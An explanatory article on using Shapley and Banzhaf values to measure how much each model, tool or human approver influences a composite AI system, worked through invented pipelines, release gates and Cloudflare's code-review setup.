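# Using Shapley and Banzhaf values to measure influence in composite AI systems

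## Composite AI systems and the question of influence

A composite AI system is one whose output depends on several separable parts: models, data, tools, rules and people. One example is an assistant that searches a company's documents, drafts a reply with a language model and passes doubtful cases to an employee. Another is a group of models that vote on an answer. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are two numerical measures of each part's influence on the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players gain by acting together. The American jurist John F. Banzhaf began work on his in 1965 to measure the power of voters.

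Researchers mostly use the term *compound* AI systems. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, define these as systems that tackle AI tasks with several interacting components, and note that "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" mean much the same thing. A second survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), traces the term to a post by the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. It excludes models that have only had further training, because no other component has been added. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the components into models, algorithms that route requests and combine results, and tools such as databases and search indexes. The models can be identical. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation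 in Compound AI Systems*, describe a common design that queries several copies of one model with different prompts and aggregates the outputs. "Composite" is broader than "compound" because it also includes the training data and the people who approve or block the result.

One such system reviews code at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, whose engineers describe it in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). When an engineer opens a merge request (a proposal to add changed code to a shared codebase), up to seven models read the change, each with a narrow task such as checking security, performance or documentation. A coordinator, usually a more capable model, collects their findings, merges duplicates and drops speculative ones. It then follows a fixed rubric that approves a change with a single warning but blocks one with any critical finding. A human reviewer can override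 the system by commenting "break glass". Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests, and engineers used this override 288 times.

Some parts of a composite system run only on certain requests. Cloudflare's release reviewer, for example, runs only when a change touches release files. Lee and colleagues represent a compound system as a graph whose connections switch on or off depending on the input.

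### Why people ask which part mattered

Suppose a faulty change gets through a system like Cloudflare's. A reviewer may have missed the fault, the coordinator may have dropped a correct finding, the rubric may tolerate faults of that kind, or a person may have forced the approval. Each possibility calls for a different repair, and engineers want to know which one is needed before they start changing prompts.

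Researchers working on failure attribution try to automate the search by giving a language model the transcript of a failed run and asking it to name the agent and the step at fault. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a benchmark of failed runs in which annotators had marked the mistaken step. On the long, hand-crafted transcripts, which average 29 steps, the best score for naming the step was 39% (Claude Opus 4.8), and the best for naming the agent was 82% (Claude Opus 5). Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run. The test set was probably small, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/28, but the gap between the two scores is too large to be explained by that.

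Cost is another reason to measure influence. Cloudflare reserves its most expensive models for the coordinator, and these account for about 52% of its model costs. It is hard to judge from the logs whether the coordinator is worth that much. The code quality reviewer produced 74,898 findings in the month and the security reviewer 11,985, but these counts don't show how many of the findings a different reviewer would have caught anyway. A company that buys models and data from several suppliers has the same difficulty if it wants to pay each according to what it adds.

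Auditors and courts also have reason to ask about influence. An auditor who finds a human approver on the organisation chart will want to know whether that person's decision can change the outcome, and whether it ever does. It seems unfair to hold someone to account for an outcome they could not have changed.

### A pipeline and the language of games

A small invented system is enough to introduce the terms. A question-answering pipeline has a retriever R, which looks up relevant passages, a generator G, which writes the answer, and a checker C, which inspects the answer and may correct it. Its score is accuracy, the fraction of test questions that it answers correctly. Engineers run it with every combination of parts and get these results:

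| Parts present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| G alone | 0.40 |
| R and G | 0.70 |
| G and C | 0.50 |
| R, G and C | 0.76 |
| Any combination without G | 0 |

R, G and C are the *players*. A player is a component, or a group of components, that the analysis treats as one unit; Cloudflare's reviewers could be seven players or one. A *coalition* is any subset of the players, treated as present while the others are absent. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) avoids the term because in ordinary politics it means an alliance whose members have agreed to act together. Here it implies no agreement, so R and C form a coalition if G is simply switched off.

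The *coalition function*, written v(S), gives the system's score when only the players in S are present, so v({R, G}) = 0.70. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the same way for pools of language models, where v(S) is the performance of a fixed method of collaboration, on a fixed task, with exactly the models in S. The empty coalition gets a floor, such as zero or the score of random guessing. The engineer has to choose whether to replace an absent player with nothing or with some weaker substitute, and this choice can change every number in the table.

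A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the change in v when the player joins it. Adding R to G alone raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.70, so R's marginal contribution is 0.30. R adds only 0.26 to G and C together, and nothing to C alone, because without G there is no answer to improve.

### A release gate

Many composite systems output a yes or a no. In a second invented system, the release gate, a code change ships if the human approver H and at least two of three reviewing models A, B and C return yes. Here v(S) is 1 if the change ships when exactly the players in S return yes, and 0 otherwise. A game in which every coalition either wins or loses is called a *simple game*. Felsenthal and Machover, writing about decision rules, set three conditions for such a game: a unanimous yes must pass, a unanimous no must fail, and an additional yes must never turn a pass into a failure.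 The release gate meets all three, and its winning coalitions are {H, A, B}, {H, A, C}, {H, B, C} and the full set of four.

H is a *veto player*, a player without whom no coalition wins. Even if all three models vote yes, the change does not ship unless H agrees. No model has a veto, because the change can ship with yes votes from H and the other two. A voter is *decisive* if changing that voter's vote alone would change the outcome. If H, A and B vote yes and C votes no, then H, A and B are each decisive, because the change would not ship if any one of them switched to no. C is not decisive, because the change ships whichever way C votes.

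Real merge rules come close to this. On GitHub, which calls merge requests pull requests, an administrator can require a set number of approvals and also approval from the code owner, the person responsible for the changed files (*Available rules for rulesets*). If the files have only one owner, that owner has the same veto as H, except against users whom the administrator allows to bypass the rules. Since September 2026, an approval by GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can count toward the required number, as GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, but once an administrator enables it, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule as a teammate's would, according to GitHub's documentation.

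### Removing one part at a time

The obvious way to measure a part is to take it out and see what happens. *Leave-one-out* is the drop in v when one player leaves the full system. It is cheap, because n players need only n + 1 runs, one with everybody present and one for each removal, whereas a table of all coalitions needs 2ⁿ. Feng and colleagues use it for this reason, as a stand-in for the Shapley value. They read a positive drop as a contribution, a drop near zero as a sign of redundancy and a negative one as harm. For the pipeline the drops are:

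- R: 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26
- G: 0.76 − 0 = 0.76
- C: 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06

The individual drops sum to 1.08, but the whole system's accuracy is only 0.76, so the drops cannot be shares of that accuracy. Nothing works without G, so G's drop alone is 0.76, and the excess of 0.32 is the sum of R's and C's drops. R's drop of 0.26 depends on G being there to use the passages, so the same gain is counted in both R's drop and G's.

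Scaling the three drops in proportion so that they add up to the total does not work in general, although here it would give about 0.18, 0.53 and 0.04. If the release gate's rule did not include H, any two of A, B and C would suffice. When all three return yes, removing any one model changes nothing, because the other two still satisfy the rule. All three drops are then 0 while the total is 1, and no scaling of zeros can produce 1. With H back in the rule, the drops are 1 for H and 0 for each model. These add up to the total, but they assign no influence to the models in a system that cannot ship a change unless two of them return yes.

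Leave-one-out goes wrong in these cases because it measures each player's contribution to only one coalition, the one containing all the other players. Reviewer A adds nothing to {H, B, C} but adds the full value to {H, B}. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a player's marginal contribution over many coalitions, but they weight coalitions of different sizes differently.

### Four things called influence

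It helps to know what an influence score is for before calculating any averages. People use "influence" to mean at least four things, and a part of a system can have a great deal of one and none of another.

The right to settle an outcome depends only on the rule. H has a veto in the release gate whether H studies every change or approves them all unread. Felsenthal and Machover call this a priori power and distinguish it from actual power, which depends on how people vote. The number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to a priori power. They point out that Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972, and that this vote could never affect the result. A proposal needed twelve votes, and the other five members had either four or two each, so their total was always even. If they fell short of twelve, they had at most ten, and Luxembourg's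 vote could not make up the difference. Using a right rarely does not make it smaller. Cloudflare's engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of merge requests, but they could have overridden it on the rest as well.

A part can affect quality without any such right. Anthropic runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly all of its own pull requests, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that approval remains a human decision. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments nevertheless rose from 16% to 54%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure comments rather than faults that would otherwise have shipped. Still, so many more comments very likely led to some changes in the code.

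A part's effect on quality also depends on the system it is in, and its score on its own predicts that effect poorly. Feng and colleagues compared models' solo scores with their leave-one-out drops, meaning how much the system's performance fell when each model was removed, across five pools of models and three families of collaboration methods. The relationship was not statistically significant in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. The leave-one-out measure may explain some of this, because removing one of several equally strong models barely changes performance. However, Feng and colleagues report that leave-one-out closely tracks the exact Shapley value.

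A component's average effect on accuracy doesn't show how it affected a particular output. The checker in the pipeline raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76, or six more correct answers in every hundred, but it could do that by correcting ten wrong answers and spoiling four right ones. For a user who received one of those four, the checker caused the error. Failure attribution research studies this kind of influence, but researchers disagree on how to define it. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure, on the ground that this is the most useful place to make a repair. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Suppose that R fetches the wrong passage, G writes a wrong answer from it, and C, which could have caught the error, lets it through. The decisive error is R's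 under the first definition and C's under the second. Several steps may also qualify under a single definition. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests each step by correcting it and letting the run continue, and notes that more than one step may pass this test in the same failed run.

A fair share of credit is different again, because the shares must add up to the whole. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in the journal version of *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish I-power, a voter's potential influence over the outcome, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners. In *Voting power measurement* (2005), they trace much of the confusion in their field to writers who mixed the two and treated influence as if it were money. This fails in the release gate because, when H, A and B return yes and C returns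 no, three voters are each decisive, but a bonus for the one release would have to be split between them. Someone who pays the suppliers of R, G and C out of one budget needs numbers that add up to exactly that budget, while an engineer who only wants to know whether the checker is worth its running cost can make do with the 0.06.

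## How the Shapley value divides a total

The Shapley value divides the pipeline's accuracy of 0.76 among R, G and C without remainder, as a payment out of one budget requires. Shapley (1953) introduced it for a different purpose in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, so that theorists could study games that depend on other games. He assumed that the players cooperate, that they can transfer their gains to one another, and that the coalition function v represents the game adequately. The second assumption fails here, because a retriever cannot transfer accuracy to a checker. The calculation still works for AI systems, but using it there requires a new justification.

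### Averaging over joining orders

Imagine that the parts join an empty pipeline one at a time, and credit each part with the change in accuracy when it joins. Three parts can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to R | Credit to G | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, G, C | 0 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| R, C, G | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| G, R, C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| G, C, R | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
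| C, R, G | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| C, G, R | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 0.137 | 0.587 | 0.037 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. Each row adds up to 0.76 because its credits are the changes in score as the empty pipeline is built up to the full one. The averages therefore also add up to 0.76, apart from rounding. If the empty coalition scored above zero, for example by random guessing, the credits would add up to the full pipeline's gain over that score. The orders are used only for averaging, since R always runs before G in the real pipeline.

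Listing orders soon becomes impractical, since ten players can join in more than 3.6 million of them. But a player's credit depends only on who has already joined, whatever order they came in, so one can collect the orders by coalition. For a player i in a game with n players, this gives Shapley's formula:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining either single player and 1/3 for joining both. R's value is 1/6 × 0.30 for joining G plus 1/3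 × 0.26 for joining G and C, which again gives 0.137.

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, which the coalitions of that size share equally. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, works out the weights for five players. Joining nobody or all four others has weight 1/5, while joining a particular pair has weight only 1/30, because six possible pairs share the 1/5 for their size. The Banzhaf value instead counts every coalition equally.

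### The four axioms

Shapley derived this average by listing properties that a value should have and proving that only one value has them all. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the four properties usually listed.

Under the efficiency axiom, the values add up to the score of the full system. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value. This applies to two copies of one model in the same role, and also to a cheap model and an expensive one that raise the score equally, because v does not include price. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the score of any coalition, such as a logging tool that records answers without changing them. A backup model that takes over when the main model is missing is not a null player, because it adds to the score of coalitions that lack the main model, even though its leave-one-out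 drop is zero.

Additivity applies to two games with the same players. If one game's total is the number of billing questions answered correctly and the other's is the number of technical questions answered correctly, a component's value for all the questions must equal the sum of its values in the two games. Hart gives another interpretation, in which the players will play one of two equally likely games, and each player's value before the game is chosen is the average of its values in the two.

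Some writers list only three axioms. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's original version, which combines efficiency and the null player axiom into one. This combined axiom requires that if only the members of a group T ever affect the score, their values add up to v(T).

### Dividends, and why only one value fits

The proof of uniqueness also gives a quicker way to calculate the value. It starts by splitting v into *dividends*. A coalition's dividend is the part of its score that its sub-coalitions do not account for. In the pipeline, G alone has a dividend of 0.40. R and G together score 0.70, so their dividend is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. G and C together score 0.50, so their dividend is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. These three dividends add up to 0.80, but the full pipeline scores only 0.76, so the dividend of all three parts together is −0.04. Every other dividend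 is zero.

Each dividend defines a small game of its own. Take the game that pays 0.30 if R and G are both present and nothing otherwise. C is a null player in it, so C gets zero. R and G are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get the same amount, and by efficiency that amount is 0.15. The first three axioms settle every game of this kind. Since v is the sum of these games, additivity then settles v as well, and no freedom remains. The Shapley value must split each dividend equally among the members of the coalition that creates it:

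- R: 0.30/2 − 0.04/3 = 0.137
- G: 0.40 + 0.30/2 + 0.10/2 − 0.04/3 = 0.587
- C: 0.10/2 − 0.04/3 = 0.037

The negative dividend probably means that R and C correct some of the same answers. C adds 0.10 to G alone but only 0.06 when R is also present. The Shapley value splits this loss equally among all three parts by symmetry, since the dividend appears only when all three are present. Because G also gets a share, the split is hard to defend as a statement about which parts caused the overlap.

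Hart describes a result, found with Andreu Mas-Colell, that links the Shapley value to leave-one-out. The drops in v when players are removed from the full group one at a time do not generally add up to the total. Exactly one other function of coalitions, the *potential*, is zero for the empty coalition and has drops that do add up to the total, and those drops are the Shapley values. A coalition's potential is the sum of the dividends inside it, each divided by the number of players who share it. For G and C, the potential is 0.40 + 0.10/2 = 0.45, and for the full pipeline it is 0.587. The difference, 0.137, is R's Shapley value.

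### The value of a vote

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik soon applied the value to simple games in *A method for evaluating the distribution of power in a committee system* (1954), hoping to detect biases that a voting system's designers had neither intended nor suspected. As all the voters join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them changes it from losing to winning. That voter is *pivotal*, and a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all joining orders in which that voter is pivotal.

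The release gate's four players can join in 24 orders. The approver H is pivotal when at least two of the models A, B and C have already joined, which happens whenever H comes third or fourth. That is 12 orders, so H's index is 1/2. Model A is pivotal only if it comes third, with H and one other model ahead of it. This happens in 4 orders, so A's index is 1/6, and by symmetry so are B's and C's. Leave-one-out, starting from a unanimous yes, credited only H.

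Napel recounts the usual story behind these orders, in which the most enthusiastic voters declare their support first. The pivotal voter is the most reluctant of those whose support the motion needs, and so can demand concessions. This story may fit a parliament but not the release gate, where the models cannot bargain over the change.

The index also cannot show an auditor whether a person can only block releases or only force them, and for safety the difference is large. If the rule is changed so that a release needs either H's consent or the consent of two models, H can force a release alone but cannot stop one that two models support. H is pivotal when H comes first or second, which is again 12 of the 24 orders, so H's index is still 1/2 and each model's is still 1/6.

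This pair of rules also illustrates the axiom that replaces additivity for simple games. The sum of two simple games is usually not a simple game, because a coalition that wins both would score 2. Napel instead gives the *transfer property*, which says that the sum of a voter's power under two rules must equal its power when a motion has to pass both rules plus its power when a motion has to pass either. H has power 1 if H alone decides and 0 if any two models decide, which adds up to 1. H has power 1/2 under each of the two combined rules, which also adds up to 1.

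### Whether the axioms suit influence

Symmetry and the null player axiom seem hard to object to. Additivity is more open to objection, but the Shapley value is not unique without it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that dropping any one axiom makes other rules possible. Without additivity, for example, a rule could divide the total equally among all players who are not null players. This rule is efficient and symmetric and gives null players zero, but it would assign 0.253 each to R, G and C, which is absurd as a measure of what they do.

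Additivity is convenient for payments because suppliers receive the same amount whether the company settles accounts for each batch of questions or for all of them together. It is less clear why influence should be additive. A checker's value over a test set is the average of its values on the individual questions, so a checker that spoils as many answers as it corrects can end up at zero. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, encountered the same cancellation when they added up the importance of inputs over many people. They avoided it by squaring the differences before applying the Shapley formula, which changes v but keeps additivity.

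A good reply to the complaint about additivity is that the Shapley value can be derived without it. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced additivity and the null player axiom with a condition he called strong monotonicity. It requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, the player's value must be at least as large too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric value that satisfies this condition.

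The condition makes sense for components. If a better generator raises the accuracy of every coalition containing G by 0.10, R still adds exactly what it added before, so its score should not change. Under the Shapley value, R stays at 0.137 and G gains the whole 0.10. The equal split would raise R from 0.253 to 0.287, even though R did not contribute to the improvement.

The null player axiom follows easily. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, as they would be in a game where every coalition scores zero. Efficiency and symmetry give every player zero in that game, so the null player must get zero in the original game too. Additivity is harder to derive. Young's proof removes dividends one coalition at a time. Removing the dividend of G and C leaves R's marginal contributions unchanged, so it must also leave R's value unchanged. Repeating such steps determines the whole value.

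Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the usual axioms determine a game's value even when they are imposed only on the games that can be built by adding and subtracting that game and its subgames. For the pipeline, the subgames are the pipelines that remain after permanently removing some of the parts. The reasoning therefore does not require comparing the pipeline with invented games that are unrelated to it.

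Young's argument still needs efficiency, which is obviously right for dividing a payment but is the assumption hardest to justify for measuring influence. Suppose that a release needs the consent of every approver. With two approvers, each has an index of 1/2, and with ten, each has only 1/10, because the shares must add up to 1. Yet each approver can stop any release in both cases. Efficiency also makes the pipeline's numbers easy to misread. R's Shapley value is 0.137, but the pipeline would lose 0.26 in accuracy without R. An engineer deciding whether to keep the retriever should look at the 0.26.

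### Joint effects

A single number per player also doesn't show how the players work together. Suppose that in a second pipeline R always adds 0.137, G always adds 0.587 and C always adds 0.037, whichever other parts are present. The Shapley values are the same as in the first pipeline, but without a generator, R adds 0.137 in the second pipeline and nothing in the first.

The dividends differ between the two pipelines, and together they determine v completely. But there is one for every non-empty coalition, which is too many to read when a system has ten parts. *Interaction indices* are a compromise. The usual index for a pair of players takes the gain from adding both to a coalition of the others and subtracts the gains from adding each alone. It averages this difference over all such coalitions, using the Shapley weights for a game in which the pair counts as one player.

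In the pipeline, R and G together add 0.30 more than the sum of their separate contributions when C is absent and 0.26 more when C is present, so their interaction index is 0.28. The index is 0.08 for G and C. It is −0.02 for R and C, so they partly replace each other. In the release gate, H and any model have an index of 1/3, because each needs the other when exactly one of the remaining two models votes yes. Any two models have an index of −1/6, because they need each other when the third model votes no, but either is enough when it votes yes, and the second case has more weight. The models are therefore partial substitutes, which an engineer could not tell from the Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/6 alone.

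### Shapley values as explanations

Most of the debate about Shapley values in machine learning is about methods that treat a model's inputs, rather than the components of a composite system, as the players. To explain one prediction, such as a refused loan, these methods divide the prediction among inputs such as income, age and postcode. SHAP is a widely used family of these methods. Kumar and colleagues argue that the results fail as explanations in general, and much of their argument depends on how v is defined.

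A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to define v for cases where only some inputs are present. What Kumar and colleagues call the conditional approach averages the model's predictions over people who share the applicant's known values. What they call the interventional approach keeps the known values and fills in the rest from the data without regard to them. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but ignores ethnicity, and the two are correlated. The conditional approach can give ethnicity some of the credit, because knowing it changes the expected prediction, while the interventional approach always gives it zero. Some researchers want ethnicity to receive credit in such cases, since this can expose discrimination by proxy, and others consider it paradoxical.

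Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional approach needs a model of how all the inputs relate to one another, which the analyst must build separately. The interventional approach feeds the model combinations of inputs that cannot occur. If a third input is always the product of the first two, filling it in independently breaks that relation, and the explanation then depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. They cite an attack in which Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

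Their next objection applies directly to composite systems. They show that adding an exact copy of an existing input to a model changes the values, although the model's behaviour stays the same. In the pipeline without the checker, G has 0.55 and R has 0.15. If we add a second retriever that returns the same passages, either retriever brings accuracy to 0.70 and both together bring it no higher. G then rises to 0.60 and each retriever gets 0.05. The total for retrieval falls from 0.15 to 0.10, even though the pipeline's answers are the same.

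They also compare Shapley values with what people want from an explanation, and conclude that the game does not suit the purposes its users propose it for. That seems right for individual decisions. A refused applicant may want to know what to change, but cannot tell from income's share of the prediction whether earning more would have helped.

Some replies accept the criticism and modify the method. Frye and colleagues, whose proposal Kumar and colleagues discuss, drop symmetry and average only over the orders in which causes join before their effects. A redundant copy then gets nothing, and the other values do not change. Kumar and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to how much the analyst already knows about the causes. For example, if the pipeline's parts may join only in the order they run, R gets 0, G gets 0.70 and C gets 0.06.

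Mase and colleagues avoid impossible inputs by using only real cases. To find v for income and age, they average the predictions for everyone in the data whose income and age resemble the applicant's. But few people may resemble the applicant in every respect, so some averages use very little data. Mase and colleagues agree with Kumar and colleagues that the choice involves a trade-off. They also say that "importance" has no single meaning, so analysts should expect to need several methods.

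Another reply is that the fault lies in the step before the Shapley formula. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, distinguish two functions, the model and the coalition function v that the analyst builds from it. The axioms apply only once v has been chosen. Because v also depends on the data, it may respond to an input that the model ignores entirely. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes stating axioms for the step from the model to v as well, and proving that the two sets together give guarantees for the explanation as a whole.

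The disagreement continues, but it is now clearer what it is about. In a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method of dividing a prediction among inputs relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The conditional and interventional versions of v are equal only when the inputs are independent, so in practice they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

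An engineer can often switch off one component of a composite system and run the rest, so v({G, C}) can be a measured accuracy. Explaining a single model's loan decision requires an estimate instead. The remaining components may still face unfamiliar inputs, however. A generator trained to answer from retrieved passages may do worse without them than one built to work alone, and the Shapley value would credit part of that difference to the retriever.

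## How the Banzhaf value counts decisive positions

The Banzhaf value averages the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's Banzhaf value is therefore the fraction of the other voters' possible vote combinations in which that voter decides the outcome. The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, after the founding of the United Nations raised the question of how a world assembly should vote, but hardly anyone took it up. Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 in a critique of weighted voting in American legislatures, and the sociologist James Coleman did so again in 1971, apparently without knowing Banzhaf's work.

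Felsenthal and Machover think that the neglect of Penrose's work confused the field for almost half a century. Shapley and Shubik claimed in 1954 that any other scheme would be logically inconsistent. The claim was false, but few readers had reason to doubt it. Coleman objected that a committee rarely has a prize to share. It decides whether to take an action, and the winners cannot divide the consequences. The same is true of a code release, so the Banzhaf value is closer to what an auditor of the release gate wants to know.

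### The formula and the two examples

For a player i in a game with n players, the Banzhaf value is:

ψᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions S that do not contain i, as in Shapley's formula, but the weight does not depend on the size of S. In a simple game, each bracket is 1 if i is decisive and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts i's decisive positions, or *swings*.

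In the release gate, the three models can vote in eight ways. H is decisive in the four where at least two models say yes, so H's value is 1/2. Model A is decisive only if H and exactly one of B and C say yes. That happens in two of the eight ways H, B and C can vote, so A's value is 1/4. B and C have the same value as A.

*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the Banzhaf value that needs only a list of the winning coalitions. The value is twice the number of winning coalitions that contain the voter, minus the total number of winning coalitions, all divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. The gate has four winning coalitions. H is in all four and A is in three, so their values are again 4/8 and 2/8. The subtraction works because any coalition that wins without A also wins with A, so these pairs cancel and leave only the winning coalitions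 that need A.

The same formula works for graded scores. The retriever R adds 0 to the empty pipeline, 0.30 to G, 0 to C and 0.26 to G and C together, so its Banzhaf value is the average of these four gains, 0.14. The generator G gets 0.59 and the checker C gets 0.04. These are close to the Shapley values of 0.137, 0.587 and 0.037, but the Banzhaf values add up to 0.77, while the full pipeline scores 0.76.

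The extra 0.01 comes from how the Banzhaf value divides dividends. When k players create a dividend together, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/k of it, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. The two fractions are equal for one or two players, but for three players they are 1/3 and 1/4. The pipeline's three-way dividend is −0.04, so the Banzhaf value assigns −0.01 to each of the three parts and leaves −0.01 unassigned. The gap between the two values can be much wider in a large system. If ten parts produce a gain only when all ten are present, each part's Shapley value is 1/10 of the gain, and its Banzhaf value is 1/512 of it.

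In the release gate, H has 1/2 under both values, but each model rises from 1/6 under Shapley to 1/4 under Banzhaf, because the two values weight coalition sizes differently. With three other voters, the Shapley value gives a total weight of 1/4 to each size from zero to three, while the Banzhaf value gives the sizes 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. H is decisive for every coalition of size two or three, and the weights of these two sizes sum to 1/2 under both values. A is decisive only for coalitions of size two, which the Banzhaf value weights more heavily.

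### Raw values and shares

The gate's Banzhaf values add up to 5/4. Many writers divide each value by this sum to get a *normalised index*, which is 0.4 for H and 0.2 for each model. Its entries add up to 1, like those of the Shapley–Shubik index, but the two scales mean different things. H's raw value of 1/2 is the probability that H's vote will settle the outcome if the three models vote by tossing fair coins.

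Napel warns that normalising destroys any meaningful probabilistic interpretation. Rushdi and Rushdi (2023), in *Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices*, find the normalised index the most appealing, partly because its values lie between 0 and 1, which they think allows a probability interpretation. Four of the gate's ten swings are H's, so 0.4 is the chance that a swing picked at random belongs to H. But it is not the probability of any event in a vote, because picking among swings counts a combination of votes once for each decisive voter. A combination with three decisive voters is counted three times, and one with none is left out. Napel's warning therefore holds for practical purposes.

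When a rule changes, the normalised index can also move in the opposite direction to the raw value. Felsenthal and Machover give an example that fits a team of reviewers. Three reviewers must all approve a change, and a fourth reviewer's vote does not count. Each of the three is decisive when the other two say yes, so each has a raw value of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. The team then counts the fourth vote and requires any three approvals out of four. The raw value of each original reviewer rises to 3/8, but the share falls to 1/4. Someone who looked only at the shares would conclude that the original reviewers had lost influence, although each is now decisive more often. Felsenthal and Machover admit that they too once treated the index as a share of a fixed quantity.

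Shares also don't show how strict a rule is. With three voters, each has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity. The normalised Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index are 1/3 in both cases.

However, raw values do not solve every problem with shares. When all ten approvers must consent to a release, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/10 but a raw value of only 1/512. The raw value is small because an approver's veto makes a difference only when the other nine all say yes, which rarely happens if each decides by coin toss.

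Coleman's own measures handle this case better. His *power to prevent action* is the probability that a voter is decisive, given that the proposal passes. With ten approvers, it is 1 for each. His *power to initiate action* is the probability that a voter is decisive, given that the proposal fails. In the release gate, H has a power of 1 to prevent and 1/3 to initiate, while each model has 1/2 and 1/6. If consent from either H or two models is enough instead, H's powers become 1/3 to prevent and 1 to initiate. H's Banzhaf value and Shapley–Shubik index are both 1/2 under either rule, so an auditor needs Coleman's two measures to distinguish the rules.

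Normalising either of Coleman's measures gives the same shares as normalising Banzhaf's. According to Felsenthal and Machover, this helped persuade people that Coleman had only repeated Banzhaf's work, although the measures differ before they are normalised.

### The votes behind the numbers

In his first paper, Banzhaf denied assuming anything about how likely each combination of votes was. Felsenthal and Machover point out that without such an assumption, he had no justification for counting the combinations equally. By 1968 he was writing that all combinations are equally likely a priori, which is the same as assuming that each voter decides by tossing a separate fair coin.

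Penrose noticed that, under this assumption, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 plus half the raw value, so it is 3/4 for H and 5/8 for each model. A voter with no influence still gets the preferred outcome half the time. Agreement with the outcome is therefore weak evidence of influence, and it becomes weaker when the votes are not fair coin flips. In a system that ships nearly every change, a reviewer who always says yes will agree with almost every outcome, even if nobody counts the reviewer's vote. Napel notes that Penrose's relation no longer holds when voters lean one way or depend on one another.

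The Shapley–Shubik index also corresponds to a model of voting, which Straffin (1977) described in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*. In this model, every voter says yes with the same probability t, which is drawn once from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the release gate, t could stand for the quality of the proposed change, since every voter is more likely to say yes to a better change.

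The voters decide independently once t is fixed, but their votes are correlated over many changes because they share the same t for each change. Two given voters both say yes with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for two fair coins. All four of the gate's voters agree with probability 2/5, compared with 1/8 for four fair coins.

Felsenthal and Machover object that this makes the voters act like identical clones, so the index no longer measures power from the rule alone. This objection is weaker for reviewers built on the same language model. Assuming fair coins is not neutral either. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) argue in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that real elections are much less close than independent coin tosses would make them.

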